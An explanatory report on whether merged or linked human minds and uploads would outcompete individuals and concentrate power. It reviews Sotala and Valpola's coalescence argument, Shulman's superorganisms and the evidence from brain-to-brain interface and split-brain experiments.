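# Merged Minds: Whether Group Minds Would Outcompete Individuals and Concentrate Power

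## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A group mind is any set of minds that thinks or acts as one. The idea comes from fiction, but since the 1990s a few writers have treated it as something technology could bring about, either by wiring living brains together or by running human minds as software and connecting the programs. Some of them also argue that joined minds would do better work than separate ones and multiply faster, and that they could come to hold most of the world's power. The main text on joining minds is *Coalescing Minds* (2012), an openly speculative paper by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola, who worked in computer science departments in Finland. The argument about power also draws on other work, most of which concerns copying minds rather than joining them.

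### Uploads, exocortices and merging

An upload, also called a "whole brain emulation" or "em", is a human mind that runs as software on a computer. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described how someone might make one. If scientists had good enough models of the brain's small units, such as synapses or single cells, they could take a brain apart, record each unit's state and connections, and run a model of the whole brain as a program. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of machine without knowing how the program works.

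Anyone with the hardware can copy software, which is not true of brains. A technician could read out an upload's state and write it into a second machine, creating two identical minds that would diverge as their experiences differed. The later steps of the argument depend heavily on this ability to copy minds.

An exocortex is an artificial extension of the brain that works with it as closely as the brain's own parts work with one another. Sotala and Valpola expect it to develop from medical implants, perhaps as a prosthesis for an ageing cortex. The brain and the device would probably need months or years to adapt to each other's signals. After that, the device could connect one person's brain to another's. It could also gradually take over the functions of a failing brain until the person existed only in the device, as an upload.

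Merging, which Sotala and Valpola call "coalescence", means linking two or more minds into a merged mind, so that whatever one can consciously recall, the others can too. They use the example of an economist and a physicist to show why they want such a demanding standard. A phenomenon in economics might have a parallel in physics that only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. The two could talk for years and miss it, because neither knows which piece of knowledge the other needs. An implant that let them send each other pictures wouldn't solve this, since the sender would still have to choose what to send. If each could recall what the other knows, neither would have to ask the right question first.

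Minds could also be connected more weakly. Sotala and Valpola put these weaker connections on the same scale as full union. For clarity, this report distinguishes the two and uses "light links" for connections that pass some information between minds but leave them separate. A teacher might link lightly to a student. Anders Sandberg's undated essay *We, Borg* describes the scale in terms of bandwidth, meaning how much information passes and how deep in the mind it comes from. At low bandwidth, people tell each other what they intend. With more, they can convey why they intend it. With still more, they can share the chain of thought that led to the decision, so that they can revise a plan together. At the far end, all the brains form a single neural network. Sandberg suspects there is no sharp point on this scale where several individuals become one. The members of quite a close union could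 still have different memories, values and personalities.

How much a merged mind shares doesn't determine how many streams of conscious thought it has. A normal brain has two hemispheres and, as far as anyone can tell, one stream. When surgeons cut the fibres between the hemispheres, the patient shows signs of two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola infer that wiring two brains directly together would do the reverse, leaving one mind with one focus of attention. They think an exocortex could do better by keeping the activity of several trains of thought separate while all of them drew on a common memory.

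Whether merging is worthwhile depends heavily on how many streams of thought the merged mind has. Two engineers who merge into a single stream know more than either did alone, but they can think about only one problem at a time instead of two. Their shared knowledge has to make up for the loss of a worker. A merged mind with several streams would avoid that loss, but it would need technology that does more than connect brains.

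### Merged minds, superorganisms and organisations

People use "group mind" to mean three different things, and arguments about one often turn into arguments about another.

If they form an ordinary firm, each knows what she has read or heard herself and learns the rest from what the others say and write. The firm holds them together with pay, supervision and the law. Any of them may do less than her share, or leave and take clients with her.

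Suppose instead that the hundred are copies of one upload, and that each is ready to accept its own deletion when that serves the group's aims. Carl Shulman calls such a group a superorganism in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). The copies can trust one another because they started out as the same person with the same loyalties. But their brains are not linked, so a copy that has read a long document still has to tell the others what is in it, as in the firm.

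If a hundred lawyers merged into one mind, the one who read a document would not have to report on it, because all of them could recall it. They need not have started out alike, and could have been strangers who agreed to combine their aims as well as their memories.

Organisations, superorganisms and merged minds overlap somewhat. Sandberg regards organisations and states as simple group minds with very little bandwidth, and also imagines an upload that copies itself and links the copies tightly, which would be both a superorganism and a merged mind. Sotala and Valpola mention merging with a copy of oneself as a way to think about several things at once. But evidence about one kind of group does not always apply to the others. Experiments on human teams bear mainly on organisations. Shulman's argument rests on copying and deletion, so it would hold even if nobody ever managed to join two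 brains. If it is right, uploads might fill the economy with superorganisms and never merge.

### From Stapledon to Sotala and Valpola

Olaf Stapledon gave the idea its modern form in the novel *Last and First Men* (1930), an imaginary history of humanity over about two billion years. Its Martians are clouds of microscopic units held together by radio, and in emergencies they form a single mind spanning the planet. This became possible after one Martian race achieved closer unity than the others, learned to act as a single body, and exterminated every rival. The common mind was no wiser than a single Martian, because its members were too alike to add much to one another. New ideas still had to start privately with individuals before the common mind would adopt them. Stapledon calls it "Leviathan endowed with consciousness", after Hobbes's image of the state. Much later in the book, the last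 human species builds a better version from groups of ninety-six people with deliberately different temperaments, and these groups can think in ways no member could alone.

Stapledon's story is fiction and proves nothing, but it separates the claim that a group mind would coordinate better from the claim that it would think better. Later writers tend to conflate the two. His Martians won their wars through coordination alone, which illustrates how a group mind could defeat everyone else without being any better at thinking.

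The economic part of the argument comes from Hanson's essay. Once uploads exist, an upload who is content to work for low pay can keep making copies as long as the copies earn enough to support themselves, and copies of one person could come to make up a large share of a profession. Wages would fall, and the values of a few willing uploads would quickly spread through the population. Hanson assumed that uploading would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, and treated uploads as separate minds throughout. He mentioned merging only near the end, as something that might happen to copies once people understood the brain well enough to alter it substantially. He thought the upload era would be over by then and prediction would be very hard.

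*We, Borg* cites works up to 1997, so it was probably written a few years after Hanson's essay. It is about what Sandberg calls a "borganism", after the Borg, a race of linked cyborgs in *Star Trek*. Sandberg thought group minds would solve some large classes of problems much more efficiently than collections of individuals. The essay also contains an early objection to the idea that they would take over. Multicellular animals and insect colonies are nature's nearest equivalents, yet most organisms are still single cells and most animal species do not live in colonies. Group minds might likewise be good at some things without beating every other way of life, particularly as outsiders could live by exploiting them. The comparison is fair for numbers but less useful for judging power, since separate minds could be in the majority and still control very little.

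Shulman summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, as warning that unrestrained competition among uploads could largely remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. Shulman's paper added that the winners of such a competition might be groups of self-sacrificing copies.

Sotala and Valpola observed that in most of this work, uploads could multiply but stayed "basically separate". Two copies started with the same memories but had no special way to share new ones. Sotala and Valpola dropped that assumption and asked how selection would work among minds that could merge.

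### The argument in six premises

Most of the argument comes from Sotala and Valpola, and the last part comes from Shulman. Neither paper sets it out step by step, but it depends on all of the following.

1. A physical or software link can join separate minds about as closely as the parts of one brain.
2. Useful knowledge crosses the link, so that one mind can recall and apply what another has learned.
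3. Enough minds have preferences that allow them to merge.
4. Merged minds perform better than separate ones, after the costs of merging.
5. Better performance turns into more copies, and the copies inherit the willingness to merge.
6. The advantage keeps growing until a few group minds hold most of the power.

The "enough" in the third premise may be a small number. Most people may have very little willingness to merge, which means giving up their separate identity. But if a few are willing and can copy themselves without limit, everyone else's reluctance does not stop the process. The willing minds would still have to settle their bargaining weights, the share of influence each one's preferences would have in the merged mind.

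Comparing a merged mind only with a lone human makes the fourth premise too easy to satisfy. Its rivals would include well-run organisations, superorganisms of copies, and separate minds that use light links or load one another's memories from a library. Sotala and Valpola themselves say that copying memories could be highly useful to minds that never merge. Any benefit that these rivals can get more easily reduces the advantage of merging.

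The fifth premise is the first to involve copying, which requires a different technology from merging. Two living people with exocortices might merge and prosper, but they could not spend their wealth on copies of themselves unless they were uploads or some other kind of digital mind. Sotala and Valpola suspect that the exocortex will come before full uploading. If so, merged minds could exist for a long time with selection hardly acting on them.

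The sixth premise also doesn't follow from the fifth. If merged minds outcompeted individuals but there were ten thousand of them, all rivals, power would still be widely spread. Power would concentrate only if something else made a few of them much more powerful than the rest.

### How strongly the authors put it

Sotala and Valpola are cautious. Their central claim is that if minds that are indifferent to their own identity gain an advantage by merging, such minds "may end up dominating overall". In the conclusion they write that it "seems possible that coalesced minds could quickly outcompete uncoalesced minds", but they grant in the same sentence that many people might refuse and that legislatures might restrict the practice. They don't give a probability or estimate how large the advantage would be, and they list whether the long-run results would be desirable as an open question. They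 also say little directly about power. The most extreme future they describe still contains several merged minds, which have traded almost all their memories and differ only in what they want.

Later the same year, Sotala argued more boldly in the blog post *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) that people who use technology to strip away human traits they no longer need could outcompete those who keep them, and "may end up ruling the world". Sotala's analogy is Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that shed everything it did not need for copying itself and crowded out the original in the test tube. But the post is about modifying minds in general, so it doesn't separately support the claim that merging in particular would win.

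The argument that group minds would concentrate power comes mainly from Shulman. Shulman argues that the productivity of self-sacrificing copies could easily let superorganisms dominate an unregulated market. A country that allowed them could then outgrow its rivals fast enough to gain economic and military superiority, perhaps enough to disarm them. This might end in a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body at the highest level that no rival can challenge. Shulman does not see this as entirely bad, because a singleton could also end ruinous competition.

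Shulman calls this "a very brief sketch", and none of it involves linking brains. The gains come from copying a worker at its best moment, deleting each copy when its job is done, and relying on every copy to want the same thing. For the conclusion to apply to merged minds, either merging itself would have to bring a similarly large advantage, or the merged minds would also have to be superorganisms.

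## How separate brains could be joined

The argument's first premise requires a link that joins separate minds about as closely as the parts of one brain. One natural example is the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. It lets a person name a comb felt with the left hand, even though that hand sends its signals to the right hemisphere and speech in most people depends on the left hemisphere. Sotala and Valpola take the callosum as their model and describe three ways to build a similar link between two people.

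### Three routes

The first way to join two living brains is to run wires directly between them. Each wire would pick up activity in one person's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and thought, and stimulate the other person's cortex. The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of a single brain, has 200–250 million axons, the long fibres that carry signals out of nerve cells. Sotala and Valpola think the number of artificial links should be "of a similar order of magnitude, probably at least millions". A few million is about a hundredth of the callosum's total, so this is closer to a guess than an estimate.

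If a surgeon later removed the wires, the merged mind would become two again, and neither could access what the other knew. They would have to learn anything they wanted from each other while still joined. Sotala and Valpola consider merging this way feasible in principle but don't think it is the best method.

They prefer to connect brains through exocortices. Each person would adapt to their own device before connecting it to someone else's. If the devices had a standard interface, two strangers who had each learned it could exchange sounds, images or abstract ideas as soon as they connected, much as two strangers who know English can talk as soon as they meet. An exocortex could also support several trains of thought at once, which direct wiring probably could not. In a brain, two patterns of activity in the same tissue interfere with each other, partly because active cells inhibit their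 neighbours. A device could keep the patterns apart while letting all of them alter the same stored connections.

This leaves the wiring problem unsolved. Ordinary electronics can link two devices, but each device still needs a very large number of connections to its owner's brain, at least until it has taken over most of that brain's work. The approach also leaves out everything below the cortex, and Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that those regions would need their own replacements before a person could live entirely in the device.

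The third route is to upload both people first. If one computer runs both brains, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other is much like adding a connection within either, and no electrodes have to survive in living tissue. Sotala and Valpola, following Shulman, suggest that researchers could also copy the uploads, try different ways of connecting them and delete the failures, if the uploads agreed. However, medical demand is already funding brain prostheses, which is one reason Sotala and Valpola expect the exocortex to come first.

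Uploading makes connections between two brains easy to add, but someone still has to decide which neurons to join. A programmer could add 200 million links without knowing where they should go.

### What the cortex would have to do

Sotala and Valpola argue that the cortex would handle most of the details itself. They make three assumptions about how the cortex works.

They first assume that nearly all of the cortex runs variations of one basic algorithm. If so, engineers could build an exocortex by imitating one procedure instead of hundreds. The evidence is that cortical areas can take on unfamiliar kinds of input. When surgeons rerouted fibres from the eyes of young animals into the region that normally handles sound, that region developed visual representations. Mice normally have two kinds of colour receptor, but those born with a gene for a third learn to use the extra information.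 Adults who wear a display that stimulates the tongue can come to experience the sensation as something like sight.

Most of this evidence comes from brains that were still developing. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that an adult who loses the colour area of the cortex usually stays colour-blind, whereas a small child with the same injury probably would not. They also mention a long-running dispute over whether the circuits in different areas are alike.

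Whether a mature cortex can adapt to an artificial connection matters more for merging adults, and there is better evidence on that. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) recorded from the brains of two monkeys that were jointly steering an arm on a screen. One monkey's signals controlled only horizontal movement, and the other's controlled only vertical movement. The computer also calculated movement in the other direction from each monkey's signals, but did not use it to move the arm. These unused signals would have brought the arm to the target in 26% of trials at first, but in only 12% after about three weeks, because the cells had adjusted to the direction they controlled.

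Even if two brains use the same learning algorithm, different lives will lead them to store the idea of a dog in different patterns of cells. Sotala and Valpola accept this, and they expect integration to take months or years because each side has to learn from experience what the other side's signals mean.

Sotala and Valpola next assume that attention works through biased competition. Suppose someone sees a dark shape in a hallway that could be a coat or a person. The visual areas can represent either. If the areas that handle sound have just registered a footstep, their signals add support to "person", and that interpretation wins. It then biases other areas until most of the cortex represents the same thing. Sotala and Valpola identify this convergence with attention, and they link activity that spreads across the whole cortex to what people consciously notice and later remember. An exocortex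 would therefore become part of the mind if it followed the same rules and had enough connections for the brain and the exocortex to influence which interpretation wins in each other.

The model has done well in simulations of attention. But Sotala and Valpola were optimistic in writing that science has a "fairly good understanding" of how the cortex produces the attention underlying consciousness. de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, set out what three leading theories imply about a person whose callosum has been severed. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to a central hub, and each hemisphere has its own hub. According to integrated information theory, a conscious mind exists wherever the integration of information peaks. Both theories suggest that such a person has two minds. Recurrent processing theory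 allows one mind to experience information that it never integrates, so the person might still have only one. Anyone predicting what happens when two brains are joined faces the same disagreement.

A more practical difficulty is that two people share no structures beneath the cortex, and these may help unify attention. Some split-brain patients search the left and right halves of a scene independently, as biased competition would suggest. But in other tasks their attention still seems to work as a single system, as with the attentional blink, a brief failure to notice a second target that comes soon after the first. With the corpus callosum cut, something else must be coordinating the hemispheres, and the structures beneath the cortex are the obvious candidates.

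Finally, Sotala and Valpola assume that the cortex has a built-in ability to move information around. New long-term memories depend at first on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and gradually settle in the cortex. People who lose cortex slowly can keep functions that a sudden injury would destroy. From this they infer that an exocortex could gradually take over from an ageing brain. All of these examples involve tissue that grew up as part of the same brain. The closest they cite to a test with a device is a 2010 experiment in which rats with electrodes in two areas of cortex learned to control the output of one area by using feedback delivered to the other. The experiment shows that a brain can learn to work with an artificial loop, but not that a memory would move into one.

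### How much connection is enough

Sandberg considered how much bandwidth it would take to join two minds. He estimated that speech and body language together carry 10–100 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of a brain, has a theoretical bandwidth of about 10^10 bits per second by his estimate, and he thought a link of that size would probably be enough to make two people parts of the same mind. His upper limit was about 10^18 bits per second, for brains as densely connected to each other as each is within itself.

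A capacity of 10^10 bits per second, spread over 200–250 million axons, is 40–50 bits per second for each axon. The actual traffic must be lower, because neighbouring axons often carry similar signals and few ever work at full capacity. Sandberg also mentioned that some researchers put the capacity of conscious thought at only about 100 bits per second, in which case a link with much less capacity might be enough. But such a link would carry only what somebody was thinking about at the time, and the economist and the physicist in Sotala and Valpola's example need access to knowledge that neither of them is thinking about.

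Sandberg worried that the wireless networks of the 1990s were about a thousand times too slow to join brains. Data-centre cables now routinely carry ten billion bits per second, so that part of the problem is largely solved. The bottleneck is getting signals out of one brain and into another.

It also matters where each signal ends up. *Parallel Wires*, a study of the visual part of the callosum in humans and mice, found that fibres carrying the left side of the visual scene run separately from those carrying the right. An artificial link with the right number of wires in the wrong places might deliver mostly noise, at least until both brains learned to interpret it.

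### Experiments that have linked brains

Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, connected three pairs of people to play a simple video game. The sender could see the screen but had no controls. The receiver sat in another building about a mile away, facing a blank wall and listening to music or an audiobook, with one hand on a touchpad. In half the trials, a rocket flew towards a city and the sender tried to fire a cannon by imagining a hand movement. In the other half, a supply plane appeared and the sender was supposed to do nothing. When the sender imagined the movement, electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) picked up the change in brain rhythm. A computer then triggered a magnetic pulse over the receiver's motor cortex, making the receiver's hand jerk and hit the touchpad, which fired the cannon.

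The three pairs destroyed 83%, 25% and 37.5% of the rockets. When the experimenters turned the coil over so that the pulse could not move the hand, all three scored zero. The weakest pair scored low because the sender could not control the signal reliably. Each block of 10 or 16 trials transmitted about 4 to 13 bits, and safety limits on the pulses capped the rate at 0.05 bits per second. The two nervous systems did communicate, but the signal only moved the receiver's hand and taught the receiver nothing about the rockets.

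*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a shared decision. Five groups of three people played a game like Tetris. Two senders could see whether a falling block needed to be turned, and each answered by looking at one of two lights flashing at different rates, which can be distinguished by EEG. The receiver could not see the bottom of the screen. For "yes", a magnetic pulse over the visual cortex made the receiver see a flash of light. For "no", a weaker pulse produced no flash. The receiver then chose whether to turn the block, also by looking at flashing lights, and the senders could answer again to correct a mistake. The groups averaged 81.25% correct over 16 trials, against 50% by chance.

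The experimenters also made one sender in each group unreliable by reversing that sender's message in 10 of the 16 trials. The receivers gradually learned whom to trust. Perfect communication would convey one bit per yes-or-no decision; the reliable senders conveyed an average of 0.336 bits and the unreliable ones 0.051. Because the equipment took up to ten seconds to read each decision, even a reliable sender conveyed only about 0.03 bits per second.

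| Link | Bits per second |
| --- | --- |
| BrainNet, one reliable sender (Jiang and colleagues) | about 0.03 |
| First human interface (Rao and colleagues) | 0.05 at most |
| Speech and body language (Sandberg) | 10–100 |
| Corpus callosum, theoretical capacity (Sandberg) | about 10^10 |

The fastest of these human links is at least 200 times slower than talking and about 200 billion times slower than Sandberg's figure for the corpus callosum. BrainNet's receivers also had to remember what the flash they saw stood for, and they could have gotten the same information from a lamp on the desk.

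Implanted electrodes can do more than scalp recordings, and two animal studies from 2015 used them. In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) joined up to four rats into what they called a "Brainet", recording from 15 to 66 neurons at a time. In one test, they passed a signal along a chain of three rats and back to the first. A computer stimulated the first rat's touch cortex with one of two patterns, decoded the pattern from the rat's response, and delivered the decoded pattern to the next rat. The signal made it through all four steps correctly in 35% of attempts, compared with 6.25% by chance, which implies roughly 77% reliability per step.

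In another test, three rats "forecast" the chance of rain. One received a pattern for rising or falling temperature, and the other two received a pattern for air pressure. The computer read each answer, combined temperature and pressure according to a fixed rule, and sent the rats the result as another pattern to recognise. The rats only had to tell one burst of pulses from another, so they weren't pooling knowledge about the weather. The group was right 41% of the time, compared with 17% when the experimenters gave no stimulation.

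In the largest experiment by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, three monkeys in separate rooms jointly moved a virtual arm through three-dimensional space, each contributing to two of the three dimensions. Over 11 sessions, their success rate rose from 20% to 78%. The experimenters could record from as many as 783 neurons in total, in some animals up to five years after surgery. But no signals travelled from one brain into another. The computer added up the three sets of signals, and the monkeys coordinated by watching the screen.

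None of these experiments meets Sotala and Valpola's standard for merging, and most fall well short of a useful light link. But they show that the basic steps of reading a signal, sending it and writing it into another brain work at a very small scale.

### How far implants have come

Sotala and Valpola surveyed brain implants in 2012 and found arrays of about a hundred electrodes. They judged that the technology fell several orders of magnitude short of what merging would need, but that the question was "merely one of scaling up and improving current techniques".

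Implants have since improved, mainly at reading from the brain. The company Neuralink first implanted its 1,024-electrode device in a person in January 2024, though some of the threads carrying the electrodes pulled out of the brain tissue in the following weeks. In 2025 a team led from Columbia University described a thin chip with 65,536 electrodes that rests on the surface of the brain, although it can record from only 1,024 of them at once. A group at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2024 that implants with 256 electrodes in total had turned the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text, with about 97% of the words correct. He communicated at around 32 words a minute, while most people talk several times faster.

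Going from about a hundred working channels to about a thousand took nearly two decades. Reaching a million would require another thousandfold increase, and matching the corpus callosum would require a 200,000-fold increase. Progress could be faster than it has been, and because there is already a chip with tens of thousands of contacts, electrodes may not be the limit for long.

Merging brains requires both reading and writing neural activity, and writing is harder. An electrode stimulates a small group of cells around its tip, whereas an axon connects to particular cells. The cochlear implant is the best evidence that this difference may not matter. With only 16 to 22 electrodes, it lets many deaf people follow everyday speech, because the brain learns to make sense of a crude signal. But they still receive the information as speech, at roughly the speed of speech.

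### Whether joining is the reverse of cutting

The case for direct wiring rests heavily on the split-brain operation, which surgeons occasionally use to treat severe epilepsy. In a classic test, an experimenter shows a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says "dog", but draws a fire when asked to use the left hand to draw what was there. Patients do not combine the words and report a hot dog. Sotala and Valpola predict that joining two brains would do the reverse of the operation, which assumes that a split-brain patient has two minds.

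Some researchers deny this. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) studied two patients and confirmed that they could not compare objects on opposite sides of their vision. Yet the patients could detect and locate objects anywhere in view, and recognised them well above chance. They did so equally well whether they answered with either hand or in words, even in the trials where they were most confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery splits perception but leaves one conscious person.

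Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that after years of practice, one hemisphere might signal what it had seen to the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. They cited an earlier patient, LB, who could name digits from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen, but took steadily longer for larger digits. LB explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Each hemisphere may also have some control over the hand on its own side, and deeper structures may carry rough information about location. As evidence for two streams of consciousness, Volz and colleagues pointed to tasks that split-brain patients do better than other people. For example, the patients could remember two separate visual sequences, one on each side, when people with an intact callosum could not.

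Pinto, Volz and several others from both camps then wrote the 2020 review with de Haan. They agreed that the evidence could not settle whether consciousness divides. They left open the possibility of partial unity, in which two subjects share some experiences but not all.

More recent work has favoured the classic picture of what patients can and can't do. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three patients with a fully severed callosum. They touched one woman's fingers and asked her to show where. She was right 26 times out of 26 when answering with the same hand and 4 times out of 30 with the other. All three had trouble whenever the task required one hemisphere to use what the other had received. Patients can sometimes get around this by working slowly. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who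 was very poor at matching two images across the midline but could combine information from both sides when the task made him work step by step.

Merging may not depend on how this dispute ends. Two joined people could have separate streams of consciousness and still have full access to each other's knowledge, which is what the argument about competition mostly requires. It is more useful to ask how much of the callosum that access needs, and the evidence on this has changed considerably.

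Bekir and colleagues had a fourth patient, BT. His surgeon had stopped early to avoid complications, leaving about one centimetre of the callosum at the back, in the section called the splenium. Researchers usually associate the splenium with vision, so the team expected him to fail touch and language tasks that required communication between the hemispheres. He passed them all, locating touches from one hand to the other in all 10 trials and naming four of five objects he felt with his left hand. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) reported scans of the same group of patients, which showed that those who had kept some fibres also kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres and that only a complete cut caused sweeping disruption.

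So unity probably does not rise steadily with the number of connecting fibres. There may be a threshold above which a small bundle works as well as a large one. But BT is only one patient, and some of his tests had only four or five trials. Other patients with a similar remnant did show deficits, possibly because doctors tested them within months of surgery, while BT had had six years to recover, or because their remnant was smaller. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, said in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) that the scans showed some "unusual routing" from the front of the brain to the back, and the team does not yet know how many fibres a unified mind needs.

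This is encouraging for merging, but less so than it first seems. A callosum is very roughly ten centimetres long, so if the fibres were evenly spaced, one centimetre would hold 20 million or more. That fits Sotala and Valpola's "at least millions" and is far beyond any implant. BT's hemispheres had also been fully connected for 22 years before the operation cut most of the fibres, so they had already learned to interpret each other's signals, which two strangers' brains would have to learn from scratch.

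A deeper weakness of the analogy is that even if cutting the callosum does produce two minds, that would show only that the callosum is necessary to keep one brain unified, not that a callosum is sufficient to unify two. After the operation, a patient's hemispheres still share a brainstem, a body and other connections below the cortex. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* reports that one patient still had some networks synchronized across the hemispheres four decades after surgery, which suggests that these deeper links help coordinate them. The links are not enough alone, though. Bekir's three patients with fully severed callosums still had these links but failed the tests, and in simulations described in an abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025), the links were too weak to sustain widespread coordination. But two people wired together at the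 cortex would not have even these links between them, and separate brainstems would regulate sleep and arousal in their separate bodies.

People born without a corpus callosum often show none of the problems that cutting it causes, as Bekir and colleagues note, probably because a growing brain develops other routes. Brains connected from the start might therefore adapt to each other far better than brains joined in adulthood.

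Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in Canada in 2006, are a well-known case of joined brains. They are joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Their family and doctors have described one twin reacting to what the other sees or feels, and the twins say they can share some thoughts without speaking. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and documentaries, and there have been few controlled experiments, so it is hard to tell how much passes through the bridge and how much the twins pick up from a lifetime side by side. By all accounts, though, they are two people with different tastes and personalities, who sometimes disagree. If the reports are right, living tissue connecting two brains can carry sensations, and perhaps more, for many years without merging the two minds.

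## What knowledge passes between joined minds

A link that carries sensations, as the tissue between the Hogan twins seems to, may still carry very little knowledge. The argument's second premise requires that one mind can recall and use what another has learned. That depends on whether the receiving mind can make sense of the signals and on what else comes with them.

### Why signals need interpreting

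A nerve impulse from a cell that responds to dogs looks much like an impulse from a cell that responds to middle C. Its meaning depends on which cell sent it and what is usually happening when that cell fires. Each area of the cortex learns these regularities from its neighbours over many years, and Sotala and Valpola expect two joined brains to learn them in the same way. Suppose two linked people look at a dog. While one person sees the dog, their cortex also receives an unfamiliar pattern from the other person's brain. After enough repetitions, that pattern will bring a dog to mind even when the first person doesn't see one.

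Brain scans suggest that a translation between brains can be learned. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues scanned volunteers watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, then tried to identify which short segment one person was seeing by comparing that person's brain activity with everyone else's. They were right about 30% of the time when they matched the brains by anatomy, and about 70% of the time when they first used another part of the film to work out how each person's patterns mapped onto a common set. But each point in such a scan pools the activity of many thousands of neurons, so the result is weak evidence on whether a translation exists cell by cell.

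Learning of this kind also works best for things that both people already know. An economist who never studied physics has no pattern for a phase transition, such as water turning to ice, so the physicist's signal for one would match nothing in the economist's brain. The economist could learn the physics through the link, perhaps faster than from a textbook. Alternatively, the knowledge could stay in the physicist's brain, which would use it and send the economist only the results. The economist would then lose access to the physics if a surgeon removed the link, but the physicist would still know it.

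### What merging adds to conversation

When the economist and the physicist talk, each has to know what to ask. The model of attention that Sotala and Valpola use suggests how merging could remove that need. As the economist thinks about a market that suddenly collapses, activity in the economist's cortex would spread to the physicist's, where it might activate what the physicist knows about phase transitions. If that memory gained enough support, both brains would settle on it, and the merged mind would notice that the collapse resembles a phase transition.

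A merged mind might also fail to notice connections between the fields its members know. People trained in two fields overlook plenty of them, because having two facts in one memory makes it possible to relate them but doesn't ensure it. The merged mind would start out in roughly the same position as a person trained in both fields.

A standard interface between exocortices would make such links much easier to set up. A hundred people who each had to learn everyone else's neural code would have to train 4,950 pairs, whereas with a common code each person would train once. But the interface could carry only what its users had learned to express in it, and the physicist would still need a way to express ideas that were new to the economist.

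People could also copy parts of their memories into public stores, where others could absorb them without merging with anyone. Sotala and Valpola imagine that some people would contribute out of generosity, some to spread an ideology by sharing their reasons for believing it, and some in the hope of living on through their memories. Translation is hardest in this case, because the connections that hold a memory work only together with the rest of the cortex around them, and a stored memory is separated from that cortex.

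### Copying knowledge without preferences

The most extreme future that Sotala and Valpola describe depends on copying memories and skills without also copying the preferences of the mind they came from. Whether this is possible is one of their open questions.

If knowledge is easy to copy, merged minds could trade or steal memories until they differed only in their goals. Sotala and Valpola suggest it might then make more sense to ask what resources serve each goal than what resources each person owns. But easy copying would also remove much of the reason to merge, since a mind could load a physicist's knowledge from storage and keep its own goals and identity.

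If knowledge and preferences can't be separated, every transfer of knowledge changes what the receiver wants. A mind that wanted to keep its goals would have to either refuse useful knowledge or let those goals change somewhat. Minds that exchanged a lot of knowledge would come to want similar things, even if they never agreed to merge or bargained over their aims. Contributing memories would also become a way to gain influence, since people who wanted only an ideologue's knowledge of economics would absorb some of the ideology too.

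In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes to Shulman the intuition that a mind's values are like a small file that every part of a large system could easily store. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a large mind. Parts that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

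Knowing the boiling point of water involves no preference, but much of a physicist's skill is a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. The brain seems to store some likes and dislikes apart from the memories that caused them. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with amnesia whose hand he had pricked with a hidden pin. She later refused to shake hands with him, though she could not remember why. Her aversion survived without the memory, but the stores would need memories that someone could copy without the aversions they caused.

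### A memory signal sent from rat to rat

The most relevant animal experiment, reported by Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, used memory signals from the hippocampus. Each rat pressed whichever of two levers appeared, waited, and then had to press the opposite one to get water. Rats made more mistakes after longer waits. The team had built a mathematical model that could detect the firing patterns that tended to precede a correct answer.

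Experimenters paired six trained "donor" rats with five "recipients" over 23 sessions. The recipients knew the basic routine but had never had to wait more than about three seconds. The two rats in a pair worked in separate chambers and saw the same lever at the same time. When the donor's hippocampus produced a strong pattern, a computer could imitate it with electrical pulses to the recipient's hippocampus. The recipient then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Recipients did significantly better on trials with the pulses than on trials without them, but still worse than fully trained rats. The pulses did not help when the experimenters scrambled the patterns or delivered them three seconds late.

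Two donors produced very similar patterns, which helped the same recipient about equally. So rats seem to share some of their code at this coarse scale, and the recipient did not need months to learn it.

The experiment transferred less than the phrase "memory transfer" suggests. The signal carried only "left" or "right", and the recipient already had that information because it had just pressed the same lever itself. The pulses probably strengthened a memory that the recipient was already forming. They did not give it the donor's training, and the experiment did not test whether they transferred any preference.

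### Averaging the weights of networks

Researchers can read, copy and change every connection in an artificial neural network, so they can run much more exact tests. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another. The simplest way to merge two networks of the same design is to average each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other.

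Averaging two neural networks' weights usually fails if the networks learned separately. Suppose unit 1 detects wheels and unit 2 detects wings in one network, and the reverse is true in the other. In the average, both units respond weakly to both features, and the merged network can't tell a car from a bird. Reordering the units before averaging can help. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that reordering removed almost all of the performance loss in some wide image-recognition networks.

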